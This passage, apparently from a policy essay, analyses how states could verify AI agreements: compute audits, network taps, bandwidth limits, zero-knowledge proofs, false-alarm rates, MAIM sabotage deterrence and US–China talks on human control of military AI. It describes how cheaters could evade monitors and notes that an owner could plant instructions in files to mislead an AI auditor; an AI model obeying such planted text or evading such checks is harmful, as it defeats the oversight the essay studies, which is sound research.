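4. Those computers repeat the work, compare the result with the recorded answer and look for forbidden uses.
5. A short verdict leaves the room. The inspector never sees the request or the answer.

An owner fails the check if it cannot supply traffic that matches a hash. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false, however many records there are. Cankaya adds that a state trying to cheat in secret is easier to deter than an open attacker, because it must avoid being caught even once.

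That argument assumes that an alarm means cheating. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing AI services, gives an example in which a provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the test recognises only 1 per cent of those. The auditor needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

This is encouraging, but the example assumes no false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged one honest request in a thousand, 3,000 checks would produce about three false alarms and three real ones. The LessWrong reader suspects that a cheater would hide among the false alarms and let the inspector learn to ignore them. Rarer misuse would also take more checks to find, about 300,000 if the provider cheated on one request in a thousand. Cankaya accepts that false alarms weaken deterrence, and wants the parties to measure the usual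 errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate the rest.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much hidden information the traffic could carry, so the re-run does not have to match exactly. If a permitted computation gives each token of the real answer a probability p, the unexplained information per token is

−log₂(p) bits.

At p = 0.99, a 1,000-token answer could hide about 15 bits. If the inspector could predict nothing and each token could be any of 100,000, it could hide about 16,600. An owner who secretly used the chips for something else would struggle to get the results out at 15 bits per answer.

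Companies already sell network taps, and the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture traffic on its trading network. But nobody has built Cankaya's whole system or tested it against a hostile state. Training is also harder to tap than ordinary use, because the chips exchange far more data with one another than they send to customers.

### Power meters and slow cables

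Sensors that measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals could show whether a cluster did much more work than its owner declared. They expose less of the owner's work than a tap does, but they are less precise. If the inspector can only account for compute to within 5 per cent, the site with 290,000 chips could hide the work of 14,500 of them. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold.

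In another method, which Scher and Thiergart consider particularly promising, inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but give the group a very slow connection to everything else. The chips could still be used to answer questions, because text takes up little space. At four bytes a token, a connection of one megabyte a second carries 250,000 tokens a second.

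The bandwidth limit would slow training across many groups, because they have to exchange updates to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full update at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut this to about half an hour, so the limit needs a wide margin. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment would need only minor changes.

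### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could publish the hash of a model's weights, then prove that it has weights with this hash and that they turn a given prompt into a given answer. The inspector checks the proof with a short calculation, learns nothing more about the weights, and needs no device with access to the secret data.

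These proofs take a great deal of computing to produce. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself needs

2 × 13 × 10^9 × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP,

which the same chip can do in about 0.43 seconds at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The proof therefore takes about 1,900 times as long as the work. For random checks this is tolerable: a hundred such chips could produce 3,000 proofs in about seven hours. At the same ratio, proving every step of a 100-day training run would take the original cluster more than 500 years.

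Most current proof systems require the developer to reveal the model's design. They also work with whole numbers, so they prove a close approximation of what the chip did. A valid proof shows only that one computation was correct, so the inspector still needs taps, sensors or a chip count to find out what else the cluster was doing.

### Computers for checking the evidence

Re-running training and auditing taps both need a place where secret data can go in and only a verdict can come out. Nuclear inspection poses the same problem, and researchers have built devices that analyse a warhead's radiation and show the inspector only whether it passes, not the full measurement.

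*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a larger version for AI, called a *trusted cluster*. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, while the inspected side controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Cankaya is even more pessimistic about trusted chips, because nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with very simple devices.

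Cankaya would therefore use at least three small clusters, supplied by the owner, the inspector and a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their results match. A cheater would have to corrupt all of them in the same way. The inspector could still leak one bit of information by rigging its cluster to produce a mismatch, so the parties would have to limit how many mismatches they accept before investigating.

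| Method | What it can establish | What may leak | Main cost | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running training | Declared data and code produced the model | Everything, if the checking computer is insecure | Storage and a few per cent of the compute | Research |
| Attestation | A particular chip ran particular code | Little, if the chip is secure | Possibly new chips | On sale, but not secure against states |
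| Network taps | Traffic matches declared work | Hashes, and perhaps traffic patterns | Target: under 10% of the hardware's cost | Components exist |
| Sensors | Total work roughly matches the declaration | Patterns of activity | Up to one sensor per chip | Research |
| Slow connections | A group of chips is not part of a large training run | Almost nothing | Changes to cabling, constant guarding | Near-term, untested |
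| Zero-knowledge proofs | One computation was correct | Usually the model's design | About 1,900 times the work checked, in one test | Works on modest models |
| Trusted cluster | Whatever the agreed tests cover | The verdict, plus any flaw in the room's security | A guarded facility | Simple nuclear precursors |

### Can the evidence be separated from the secrets?

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley is more cautious and would not rely on an inspector's promise to ignore secrets they happen to see. He would require monitoring to have a property he calls *filterability*: the inspector's channel should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on.

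Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He thinks it provides a method but does not show that a whole inspection system could stay filterable against a hostile state.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, gives a concrete idea of how one might measure leakage. An AI auditor runs in a protected environment, reads the owner's private files and answers the inspector's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most

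40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits.

Rowstron tested a prototype on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private. The prototype's auditor judged five properties of each paper's code, such as whether it implemented the system in the paper, and correctly rejected code that belonged to a different paper. The test involved no hostile state, and the prototype sent some of the material to an outside company's model. An owner could also plant instructions in the files to mislead the auditor. The design keeps a tamper-evident record of such tricks but does not prevent them.

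Nobody could reconstruct a model from eighty bits of data. But four sessions could, in principle, reveal a 256-bit encryption key that was among the files. Even a single bit can be a serious loss if it reveals whether a navy has trained a model on recordings of a particular submarine. The parties would therefore have to restrict the questions as well as the number of answers.

Answers that are harmless on their own can also reveal secrets when combined. Daley points out that a series of attestations may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of idle chips may show how reliable a country's computing is. Together with satellite images, hiring and publications, they may reveal much more, and a rival can keep the data until it has better AI to analyse them. Deleting old records would reduce this risk, but Cankaya wants to keep evidence so that better software can search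 it for cheating later. The parties would therefore have to agree on how long to keep the records.

### Sites that do both civilian and military work

A data centre might have 100,000 chips, of which 80,000 serve companies and 20,000 serve the armed forces. An agreement limiting large training runs could treat the military chips in at least three ways.

| Rule | What inspectors can establish | What the armed forces reveal | What stays open |
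|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt military computing | How many chips are exempt, and that the civilian chips kept the rules | The size and location of the military section | Everything the military section does |
| Inspect it under managed access | That the military section did not break a specific rule | The answers, and whatever inspectors notice | Work the host conceals or moves before a visit |
| Certify only the declared civilian chips | That those chips did permitted work | Nothing | All other chips, and what happens to the finished models |

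Armed forces would accept an exemption for military chips more easily than any other rule, but it is also the easiest rule to abuse. The 20,000 chips could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, seven times the European threshold, and the owner could label more chips as military whenever it wanted to hide something. To prevent a large secret training run, the agreement could cap the number of exempt chips and divide them into groups of 128 with slow outside connections. Inspectors could check both limits without reading any military data. Each group could still perform about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, nine times the compute used for the final fine-tuning of K2-Horizon, so the army would remain free to adapt a civilian model.

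Under *managed access*, inspectors enter a sensitive site while the host accompanies them, covers some equipment and limits what they can record. Ordinary inspections are possible now, but the most demanding audits combine short-notice visits with hardware attestation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that earlier researchers judged these not yet feasible. The host needs time to hide military secrets before a visit, and could use that time to stop a forbidden job or delete its records. Taps that were already recording hashes would make such concealment harder, if the armed forces allowed them to be installed.

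Challenge inspections also depend on a state being willing to request them. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, observes that states have tended not to do so when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. At a military site, this would require sensors that rarely give false alarms, because each alarm would bring in inspectors.

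Managed access works best for narrow questions, such as whether any training run exceeded a limit. If the agreement banned particular military uses, the inspectors or their software would have to examine the prompts. An AI auditor might return only "true" or "false", but the armed forces would probably refuse to let a foreign-approved program read their plans.

Certifying only the civilian chips is much less intrusive for the armed forces, since inspectors would not enter the military section or even count its chips. It could still help a cloud company show foreign customers or regulators that its civilian business follows the rules. The certificate is weak evidence to a rival state, because forbidden work can move to the other 20,000 chips or to another site. Even on the civilian side, a 5 per cent error in the accounts would amount to 4,000 chips, which could pass the European threshold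 in 100 days.

The best way to verify a limit on large training runs is probably to certify the civilian chips and cap the exempt ones. This would limit how much training the site could hide without letting inspectors read anything that belonged to the armed forces. It would not detect the use transition, because a company could train a model on certified chips, follow every rule, and then give the army a copy on a portable drive.

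## How early and how surely must a transition be detected?

A warning is timely if it leaves enough time to respond before a rival can use what it has gained. The IAEA roughly follows this rule when it schedules nuclear inspections. For AI, the condition is

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < time until the gain is usable.

The time available to detect a transition depends on which threat a government fears. It has longer for autonomous drones than for network attacks, because drones also need factories and field trials.

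### How much time each step leaves

| Step | Rough duration | What a warning at this point still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large site | A year or more | Negotiating, withholding chips, agreeing on inspections |
| Large training run | Months | Inspecting or stopping the run, if the warning comes early enough |
| Post-training | Weeks | An immediate inspection, if the parties have already agreed to one |
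| Copying the finished model | Minutes or hours | Preparing defences against its use |

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in 27 minutes, and a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in about four and a half hours.

Suppose officials need 30 days to confirm a suspicion and another 30 to get a run stopped. If a developer spends 100 days on pretraining and 14 on post-training, the model is ready on day 114, so officials must notice the run by day 54, about halfway through pretraining, to stop it in time. A developer with twice as many chips could finish pretraining in 50 days, which would move the deadline to day 4. If the developer started from an existing base model, only the 14 days of post-training would remain, and officials would have to discover the project 46 days before it began.

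Daley writes that a regime which detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He would shorten the delays by having chips report during training, giving inspectors a quick way to challenge suspicious runs, and agreeing on the consequences beforehand. His distinction is right for a ban but a little too strict for defence, because a government that learned late of a rival's hacking model could still use the time before an attack to find and repair flaws in its networks, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing.

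### How often would an alarm be wrong?

Officials need time to confirm an alarm because many alarms will be false. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 data centres, 2 per cent of the sites are breaking an agreement. The monitor catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant sites. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 compliant sites, and the chance that an alarm is right is

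18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

The monitor is fairly accurate, but so many sites are compliant that it produces more false alarms than real ones. If 0.2 per cent of sites were in violation, about 3 per cent of alarms would be real.

A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. The table assumes both sources are equally accurate.

| When the alarm sounds | Violations caught | Compliant sites flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
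|---|---|---|---|
| The first source flags a site | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Both sources flag it | 81% | 0.25% | 87% |
| Either source flags it | 99% | 9.75% | 17% |

Requiring both sources to agree cuts the false alarms from 49 to about 2.5, but it misses nearly twice as many violations. The lower figure also assumes that the sources' errors are independent, which is hard to achieve. Thermal images and electricity records both respond to a busy site, so a popular new chatbot could cause false alarms in both. If half of the first source's false alarms also set off the second, an alarm from both would be right only 40 per cent of the time. A chip maker's sales records or an employee's testimony would be a better second source, because they go wrong for different reasons.

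How sure a government must be depends on what it plans to do. If acting on a true alarm prevents harm *M*, and acting on a false one causes harm *F*, it should act when the chance that the alarm is right exceeds

F / (F + M).

If a missed violation is 20 times as harmful as a needless inspection, asking to inspect is justified once the probability of a violation exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A single source is enough to meet that threshold. But if bombing an innocent data centre is ten times as harmful as missing a violation, the threshold for bombing is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and even two independent sources fall short.

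The formula can also justify an attack on disturbingly weak evidence. A government that believes a missed violation would mean permanent subjugation will set *M* very high. If it puts *M* at 20 times *F*, then under the formula it should bomb the site when the chance of a violation is only 5 per cent. A single alarm from the first source would be enough, even though nearly three in four of those alarms are false.

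### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and according to Daley, neither came from a technical expert. Inspections would also have given the visitors opportunities to spy.

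A hypothetical calculation shows why science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors in a year and inspectors choose which to visit at random. If one tremor is a secret test, three visits have a 15 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 35 per cent chance. If five are secret tests, the chance of finding at least one is 60 per cent with three visits and 92 per cent with seven. Whether three visits are enough depends on how much damage one or two secret tests could do and how much a cheater fears being caught.

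The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they reached no agreement on a comprehensive ban that year. The treaty they signed did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain such disputes. Instruments have known limits and measurable false-alarm rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. They can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, a state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any chance of it ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs of a test.

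Negotiators of a compute threshold would face the same arguments over how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, how soon, and with what probability. Opponents could treat every conceivable evasion as proof that the agreement was unverifiable. The historical record gives little support for requiring that inspectors catch every evasion. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from a Washington think tank, finds that few arms control agreements avoid violations altogether. Even the bans on chemical and biological weapons have been violated, but they have still reduced harm.

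### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley's main claim is that the problems of verification reinforce one another, in a loop with four steps:

1. A state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts what inspectors can collect.
2. With less data, the other side is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
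4. Meeting the higher standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

AI speeds up the loop because software that finds more violations can also extract more secrets from the same data. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement less likely.

Whether the loop grows without limit depends on how strongly each round of demands drives the next. Suppose every unit of extra access that one side demands eventually leads it to demand another *g* units. If *g* is below 1, total demand settles at 1 / (1 − g) units for each unit first demanded, which is 2 units if *g* is 0.5 and 10 if *g* is 0.9. Demands grow without limit only if *g* is 1 or more. Nobody has measured *g*, but past agreements suggest ways to reduce it.

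Restricting data creates doubt only if the data is relevant to compliance, and the neutron test for the SS-20 missile needed very little data. A higher standard of proof doesn't necessarily require more access to secret sites, because chip makers' records could add evidence from outside the data centre. Governments can also narrow the agreement, as they did with the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

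So the parties can avoid the loop, though AI is probably more exposed to it than missiles were. As algorithms improve, they would have to revise a compute threshold every few years, and each revision would give opponents another chance to raise their demands.

Daley hopes to slow the loop by having experts from both sides test monitoring methods before their governments take firm positions. The parties would agree on which kinds of cheating to test, have independent teams repeat the work, and base any new demand for access on the results. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley concedes that two decades is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

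### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that could begin without a treaty. They worried that a state might be able to dominate every other if it alone had *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expected states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they argued that if every state expected such sabotage, perhaps none would try for supremacy. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

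The sabotage would escalate in steps, from secretly corrupting a training run to open cyber attacks and then physical strikes on data centres. To reduce the risk of war, under the proposal states would explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, even if no one adopts the proposal.

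MAIM depends on early and accurate detection even more than a treaty does, because acting on a false alarm could start a war. Most criticism of MAIM is about whether states could detect the right thing in time.

**Unclear red lines.** Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers approach this point gradually, so a state can keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" is an example of this difficulty, since nobody has said what percentage should prompt a rival to act.

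Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect continuing talks to make the lines clearer. Their example is weak because, although the public doesn't know how the United States would respond to an attack on its power grid, everyone would know that the power had gone out. Governments might be unsure whether a recursion had happened at all.

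AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how states could raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a push towards superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. States could also spread false information to make their programmes look less advanced, and spies sent to check a rival's progress could steal its methods as well.

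Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how fast a recursion would go. David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. Even several months might be tight. METR needed eleven weeks to review Anthropic's research with the company's cooperation, and the result was open to dispute. A foreign intelligence agency would have less access and would then need time to persuade its government.

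MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary spying and move to verification once each can disrupt the other's projects. This would resolve the circularity if the early spying were good enough to make the threats believable. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Such a line would be easier to monitor and would leave years to respond, but it would also restrict much civilian AI.

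Sabotage may not stop an AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never halted them. To be sure of stopping a project, a state would have to attack more openly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

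The victim might also strike back. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyber attack, so China might decide not to risk such an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation, because a state sabotages a project before it can do harm. This answers the complaint that saboteurs may be hard to identify, but a country whose data centre is attacked may still retaliate.

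Hendrycks and Khoja's broader defence is that the race itself creates these dangers. They argue that states will be tempted to attack a rival close to superintelligence with or without a doctrine for it, and that agreed steps and better visibility should make mistakes less likely. This is a good argument for talks and transparency, but a weaker one for their advice against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals might find threatening, since a project that is easy to sabotage is also a more tempting target after a false alarm.

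### Why waiting was safer with nuclear weapons

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to compare the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal and gaining a prize worth *V*. If it fails, it suffers damage *D*, and it pays a fixed cost *I* either way. Striking is worthwhile only if

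V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With *D* at 100, *I* at 1 and a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than 910, but at a 50 per cent chance it would only have to be worth more than 102. Waiting was the safer choice because both sides could hide enough weapons to keep π low. Under the model's assumptions, nobody can wait safely in a race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The state that finishes second gets almost nothing if the winner controls its AI, and shares in the disaster if the winner does not.

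That assumption is open to dispute, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents several positions on it. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or stop every missile, so the loser of the race could still deter an invasion. Mueller replies that leaders may attack because they believe, even wrongly, that a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence. Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty is the danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage expects speed to make companies and states careless. Speed also shortens the time between a warning and a usable model, so Kreps's argument holds only if the race becomes much more open as it accelerates.

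Later proposals aim to reduce the harm from a missed warning. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improves its intelligence, keeps up in AI and strengthens its defences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. A government that can survive a surprise has less reason to act on an uncertain warning. But Mazarr's defences include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which would make it harder for a rival to tell what was happening there.

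Mazarr's argument also depends on progress being gradual and uneven, so that no single moment gives one side complete superiority. Most measurements support him on the general trend, but AISI's December tests suggest that particular abilities can still arrive quickly.

### Would the leading state want to be watched?

Everything so far assumes that both sides want a warning system. Daley thinks this is plausible if each expects the other to keep developing AI, neither believes a small lead will last, and both would find a surprise very expensive to respond to. A state that expects its lead to become permanent has reason not to want one, because a warning would give its rival time to catch up or interfere.

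American leaders may see their position this way. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kluth, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*). Wildeford and Delaney write that, instead of accepting mutual vulnerability, a leading country could protect its data centres, promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, and deliberately make its progress hard to follow. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than a system of sabotage threats without clear rules.

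A leader still has reasons to accept some monitoring. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, so the lead might not last. Concealment could also provoke an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments may be tempted into preventive conflict if they expect the United States to gain powerful AI alone. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the United States still lacks a clear strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of its AI, so it is not well prepared for that danger.

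Penalties could deter the leader from cheating. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that states publicly agree to punish a violator by more than it gained. If monitors catch 81 per cent of violations, as in the two-source example, a penalty of 1.25 times the gain would make cheating a net loss on average. This works for an ordinary advantage, such as a year's lead in commercial software. If the violator stands to gain lasting dominance, the other states have to impose the penalty before the model is ready, because afterwards they may be unable to.

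## Can states monitor military use and conduct instead of development?

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that rivals who cannot verify each other's capabilities should regulate behaviour that outsiders can observe. Under such an agreement, both sides could train any model they liked but would promise not to use it in certain ways, and neither would have to let inspectors into a data centre. But other states usually learn of a violation only after it has done harm.

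States have restrained the use of weapons in this way before. Gas gives an army an advantage, because even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks that spoil their aim, yet most states have refrained from using it. CNAS attributes this to the extra suffering gas causes and to the fear that an enemy would reply in kind. In wartime, that fear restrains armies more than foreign disapproval does. But while soldiers know when an enemy has used gas, they may not know whether a person or a program chose them as a target, so they would not know when to retaliate.

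### What an outsider can observe

| Rule | What others can observe | When | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Published doctrine, exercises, officials' statements | In peacetime, but only indirectly | How far software shapes the warnings and options the human sees |
| No weapon may choose and attack a target without a human | Field trials, wreckage, what a weapon does after an enemy jams its radio link | Mostly after use | Whether an operator approved a particular attack |
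| No attacks on certain targets, such as hospitals | Damage, victims, traces in computer networks | After the attack | Who did it, and whether it was deliberate |
| States must tell each other about serious AI incidents | Whether a notice arrived, how soon, and whether it fits the victim's records | Within days, if somebody notices the incident | Incidents that nobody has discovered |

The nuclear rule is simple to state but very hard to check. A president who picks one of three options prepared by software is still making the decision. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's strategy for joint command, in which AI organises incoming information, includes plans to bring in nuclear command and communications. A human could still control the decision under those plans, but a foreign government could not tell how much the software had influenced what the president saw. However, leaders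 have their own reasons for keeping the decision to themselves, so a rival may believe a promise to follow the rule without being able to check it.

Observers can sometimes infer how an autonomous weapon was used. If a drone keeps chasing a moving vehicle after the enemy has jammed its link, software is probably steering it, though an operator may have approved the target beforehand. If its settings are changed, a drone that needed permission for each attack one day might not need it the next.

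An operator's approval can also mean very little. An operator who receives 120 recommended targets an hour has 30 seconds for each. Suppose 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. A careful operator who catches 80 per cent of the errors wrongly approves about 1 per cent of all recommendations, while a hurried one who catches 10 per cent wrongly approves 4.5 per cent. In 50 strikes, a force with careful operators has a 9 per cent chance of making at least two mistaken strikes, and a force with hurried operators has a 66 per cent chance. An observer who counted two mistaken strikes would have fair evidence of poor control, but only after 50 attacks and only if they knew what the attacker had meant to hit.

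A case from 2026 shows what a human check can do. According to 陈 (2026), in *中美AI “拐点”？*, a Chinese state television text that relays a CNN report, an American intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The American military was preparing to board the ship when an officer looked further into the intelligence and found that AI had helped to produce it. A rule requiring human involvement would not have required this second look, because a human would still have made the decision if the officer had trusted the report and ordered the boarding.

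Rules on use can also fail because armies find them impractical. In the early twentieth century, states tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. CNAS recounts that they showed restraint at first but abandoned the limits once they discovered how hard these were to obey in combat. A rule that a human must approve every attack could fail for the same reason, because an army whose enemy jams its radio links must either let its drones attack without approval or stop using them.

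Bans on attacking particular targets are the easiest to monitor, since everybody can see a destroyed hospital. They would work better if they applied whether or not the attacker used AI, because investigators would not have to prove that AI was used. Attacks on computer networks are harder to judge because the victim can see the damage but may not know who caused it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

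The United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI after their presidents met in San Francisco in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been meeting unofficially since 2019, which helped prepare for these talks. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

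At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping established a regular AI dialogue and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to use this term, but Beijing said only that it respected the American choice and that the two sides should keep discussing the matter, according to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This work could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI incident involved armed forces.

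In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what Washington wanted from its next meeting with China. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would make each country's test results easier for the other to interpret. But exchanging methods does not oblige either country to reveal its results, and an army might never release a model it adapts in secret, so pre-release testing might not cover it.

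Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The accounts of what they agreed differ a good deal.

| Account | What the leaders agreed or said about human control |
|---|---|
| Xi, in the Chinese readout | Both countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Trump, the same day | Safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive; he and Xi did not discuss definitions |
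| Bessent, 20 November | Humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes |
| Bessent, later in the same interview | Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved |

The Chinese readout, which Global Times republished from the Xinhua news agency, does not mention military decisions. Trump's comments come from iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, and Bessent's come from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

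Bessent's two versions would have very different effects. A rule covering "any military decision" could apply to a ship's defences shooting down a missile, when there may be no time to ask a person. A rule about launching major operations would allow a general to order an offensive and then let drones choose thousands of targets. Xi's phrase also covers civilian AI, but it gives a monitor nothing definite to look for.

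The agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. None of these accounts mentions a provision for verifying the agreement, and no such provision seems to have come to light by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

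### Liu Chong's proposal: levels of response

A written rule would need definitions, and one Chinese proposal begins with them. On 28 September, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to the Ministry of State Security, argued that AI changes too quickly for a fixed line between safe and unsafe. He wants the two countries to track how risks change and to match each level of risk with a level of response, according to Báo Mới, which carried a Vietnam News Agency summary of a South China Morning Post report.

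This would require a shared vocabulary, so that governments, companies and researchers in both countries meant the same things by the same words. Liu gives three examples of questions they would have to answer:

- How much autonomy makes a model dangerous?
- When does a model's behaviour count as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow down or stop training?

Neither country would have to share its models' parameters or adopt the other's industrial policy. Liu wants a minimum of cooperation that could continue even if competition became fiercer, as 최 also reported in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

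His proposal addresses a weakness of fixed thresholds, since a limit on training compute can be out of date within two years. It also resembles what some American companies already do. OpenAI's High and Critical levels each require particular safeguards, so the two governments could start by comparing existing definitions. But a scale gives them more to argue about than a single red line, where a monitor only has to establish whether somebody crossed it. With several levels, the monitor must know which level a model has reached and whether its developer took the matching precautions, and a state could avoid stricter precautions by rating its own model a level too low.

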